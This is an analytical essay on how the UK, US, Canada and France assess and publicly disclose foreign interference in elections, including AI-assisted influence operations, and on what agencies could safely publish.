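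The agencies told the committee that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport led on disinformation, but the department said it mostly handled policy and did not assess hostile states' campaigns. The committee called the subject a "hot potato" that no organisation saw as its own job. It wanted MI5 to take the operational lead, but six years later the fake Scottish accounts caused much the same confusion about who was responsible.

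Part of the explanation is that MI5 had spent years on other threats. Two decades before the report, about 20% of its effort went on hostile states, but by 2008/09 work on terrorism had reduced that to 3%. The share was back up to 14.5% by 2013/14, so MI5 had people who could have worked on the referendum. The committee put more weight on the agencies' "extreme caution" about going near a democratic vote. That caution is partly healthy, because a security service that investigates a political campaign could easily be misused. But the committee argued that an agency can find out whether a foreign state is running fake accounts without taking a side in the debate.

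The agencies also had tools that academics lacked. The committee suggested that GCHQ could have tried to identify who ran suspicious accounts that researchers had already found, and that MI6 could have asked an agent about the campaign. The agencies might have found secret evidence if they had looked for it. American agencies, by contrast, completed an assessment of Russian interference within two months of the 2016 presidential election and published a summary.

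In its response, the British government stated, "We have seen no evidence of successful interference in the EU Referendum." It added that a retrospective assessment was "not necessary" because the agencies regularly assessed such threats. The first claim is probably true, but with the word "successful" in it, it could hardly have been false. The committee had already written that the impact of any interference would be "difficult – if not impossible – to assess", so the government would have had no evidence of success even if Russia had changed a million votes.

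Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told MPs in 2017 that he had seen no evidence of a Russian role, "not a sausage". *Russian Interference in British Politics* (2026), by the campaign group Open Britain, quotes him, argues that the question "was not asked" and calls for a public inquiry. "Was not asked" is slightly too strong, because intelligence chiefs did assess the Russian threat to British democracy in May 2017, though the committee had to publish their judgement with the important words blanked out. But the committee had received no assessment of the referendum itself.

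Later inquiries did not provide one. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the United Kingdom* (2025) found shortcomings in Britain's initial response to allegations of Russian interference, but no violation of the right to free elections, because states have wide discretion in how they counter such threats. The UK government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026) focused on foreign money in politics and how to reduce the risk in future.

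The lack of an assessment made it easier to suspect a cover-up. Jukes (2026) wrote in *‘A Clear Answer’* that Andy Burnham had broken "ten years of establishment omertà" over a plot by Putin when he spoke about the referendum in October 2026. The committee's report instead describes a group of institutions that each hoped another would look. But the government's handling of the report made a cover-up seem more plausible. The committee sent it to Downing Street in October 2019, and it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. Devanny (2020), in *Intelligence oversight in the UK is at risk*, thought the circumstances raised serious questions about the future of independent scrutiny.

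### The same phrase in Washington

American agencies also found no evidence of successful interference in the 2024 election, according to people familiar with a classified review (Matishak, September 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). "No evidence" carries more weight here because the agencies had looked. The review found that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns, that Russia's was the most significant and favoured Trump, and that China targeted particular races.

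"Interference" probably has a narrower meaning here. American specialists usually reserve the word for disrupting an election or its count, and call propaganda "influence", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) explains, drawing on an interview with Jessica Brandt, who ran the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 campaign. Official reviews study how common influence operations are and how they work, not their effect on votes. A finding that nobody tampered with the count therefore leaves open whether propaganda moved any voters.

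The leaked findings help test whether secret evidence explains the gap. Analysts with access to everything the US government knew about 2024 ranked the three countries much as the agencies had in public during the campaign, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that AI had a hidden success. The full text may contain more, but a public version due in 2025 had still not appeared when Matishak wrote.

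### When people have seen the files

Other secret material has supported less than politicians claimed. Romania's declassified files contained good evidence of a hidden campaign but did not prove which state, if any, was behind it. In July 2026 Trump released intelligence records to support a televised warning about American elections, in which he accused China of perhaps "the largest compromise of election data in history". Matishak notes that the data were publicly accessible voter files. According to DiMolfetta's *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (2026), the records added detail on Chinese collection and on arguments among analysts but did not undercut the established findings about 2020. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) found that the records cast doubt on some of Trump's own claims.

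Canada offers the clearest comparison, because a judge read the intelligence behind an official claim. In June 2024 a committee of parliamentarians with security clearance reported that some of their colleagues had been "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere in Canadian politics. Newspapers began to ask who the traitors were. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, reported in January 2025 that she had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament, although some members had behaved naively or shown poor judgement. She wrote that some of the committee's findings were more definitive than the underlying intelligence could support.

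Governments choose most of what they release, so these cases are not a fair sample. The 2019 documents and the warehouse fire show that secret evidence can be as good as officials implied, but in both cases the claim was about who had done something. The disclosures that disappointed people were mostly about how serious an operation was or what it had achieved.

### Three ways of deciding what to publish

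In 2019, Canada introduced a protocol for telling the public about election incidents. During a campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants receives intelligence and decides whether an incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. If so, the panel tells the public. Because officials decide, a prime minister can't announce or suppress an attack on a rival during a campaign.

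The bar for a public announcement is very high. The panel made none in 2019 or 2021, although in 2021 false stories about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative MP, circulated in Chinese-language media before he lost his seat near Vancouver. Many Canadians learned of the agencies' concerns about foreign interference only more than a year later, from leaks to journalists that led to Hogue's inquiry. She found a reasonable possibility that the stories had affected the result in Chiu's district, though she could not be certain. She found no sign that interference had changed which party formed the government.

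Yet in her final report Hogue also called information manipulation the "single biggest risk" to Canadian democracy. This is compatible with the finding about two past elections, because her warning is partly about where technology is heading. But she had seen the secret evidence, and it showed at most a few districts affected, so it is a misreading to quote her warning as proof of a large hidden effect.

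During the 2025 campaign, Canadian officials held regular briefings on incidents well below the panel's threshold. In April, before the vote, they publicly named a WeChat account that they linked to a Chinese Communist Party body. They described its posts about the prime minister, Mark Carney, and estimated that the posts had received between one and three million views. They judged that the election remained free and fair.

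In 2024 US agencies made frequent public statements, sometimes more than one a week, Matishak reports. Intelligence staff checked whether a report was credible, and senior officials then decided whether to tell the target, Congress or the public. On 25 October the agencies announced that Russian actors had made a video that seemed to show someone destroying votes for Trump in Pennsylvania. The video had begun to spread a day earlier. Early judgements are more likely to be wrong, and frequent announcements can give a minor video an audience it would not otherwise have found.

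Officials told Congress that AI tools had widened the range of groups running influence campaigns to include Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia, but they planned no public warnings before the 2026 midterms. The public instead heard about Russian and Chinese efforts from the Democrats Warner and Himes, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). The other side can more easily dismiss a warning from politicians whose own party is the target.

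France avoids much of the secrecy problem by giving the investigations to VIGINUM, which collects only publicly available data. Its technical reports can list the accounts, web addresses and dates behind each conclusion, as its Storm-1516 analysis did, so journalists can check them. But public data rarely reveals who ordered or paid for an operation. French ministers may have secret evidence on that, and readers have to trust them when they accuse a government by name.

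### What an agency could release safely

A yearly public statement from the AI Threat Assessment Centre might read, with invented figures: "We established that foreign states used AI in 10 to 20 operations aimed at the British public (high confidence). Russia ran most of them (moderate confidence). Two reached national news outlets. We have not assessed whether any changed how people voted." The last sentence would reveal no secrets to Russia, and a similar one about 2016 would have saved ministers much of the trouble over the Brexit referendum.

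Security services can separate use from effect in this way, and give a confidence rating, without revealing secrets. They need to be more careful with the number of cases. If Russia ran 30 operations and read that Britain had found exactly 12, it would learn that 18 had gone undetected. Giving a range or publishing a year late makes that harder to work out.

Agencies could also check their own forecasts. If analysts rated 20 events as "likely", meaning 55% to 75%, about 11 to 15 of them should have happened. If only five did, that would suggest the analysts were too alarmed, while 19 would suggest they were too cautious. An agency could publish how many happened without listing the events. The new centre would be a good place to start, because it has no old forecasts to defend.

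Corrections would help most after a crisis, when officials have to speak before they know much. In the autumn of 2024, the government could have issued a two-line update on the Southport disorder, saying what an official told MPs only much later, that her department had no specific indicators of foreign interference at the time. The Intelligence and Security Committee made the same point about the referendum, writing that even a finding of minimal interference would have been a "helpful reassurance to the public".
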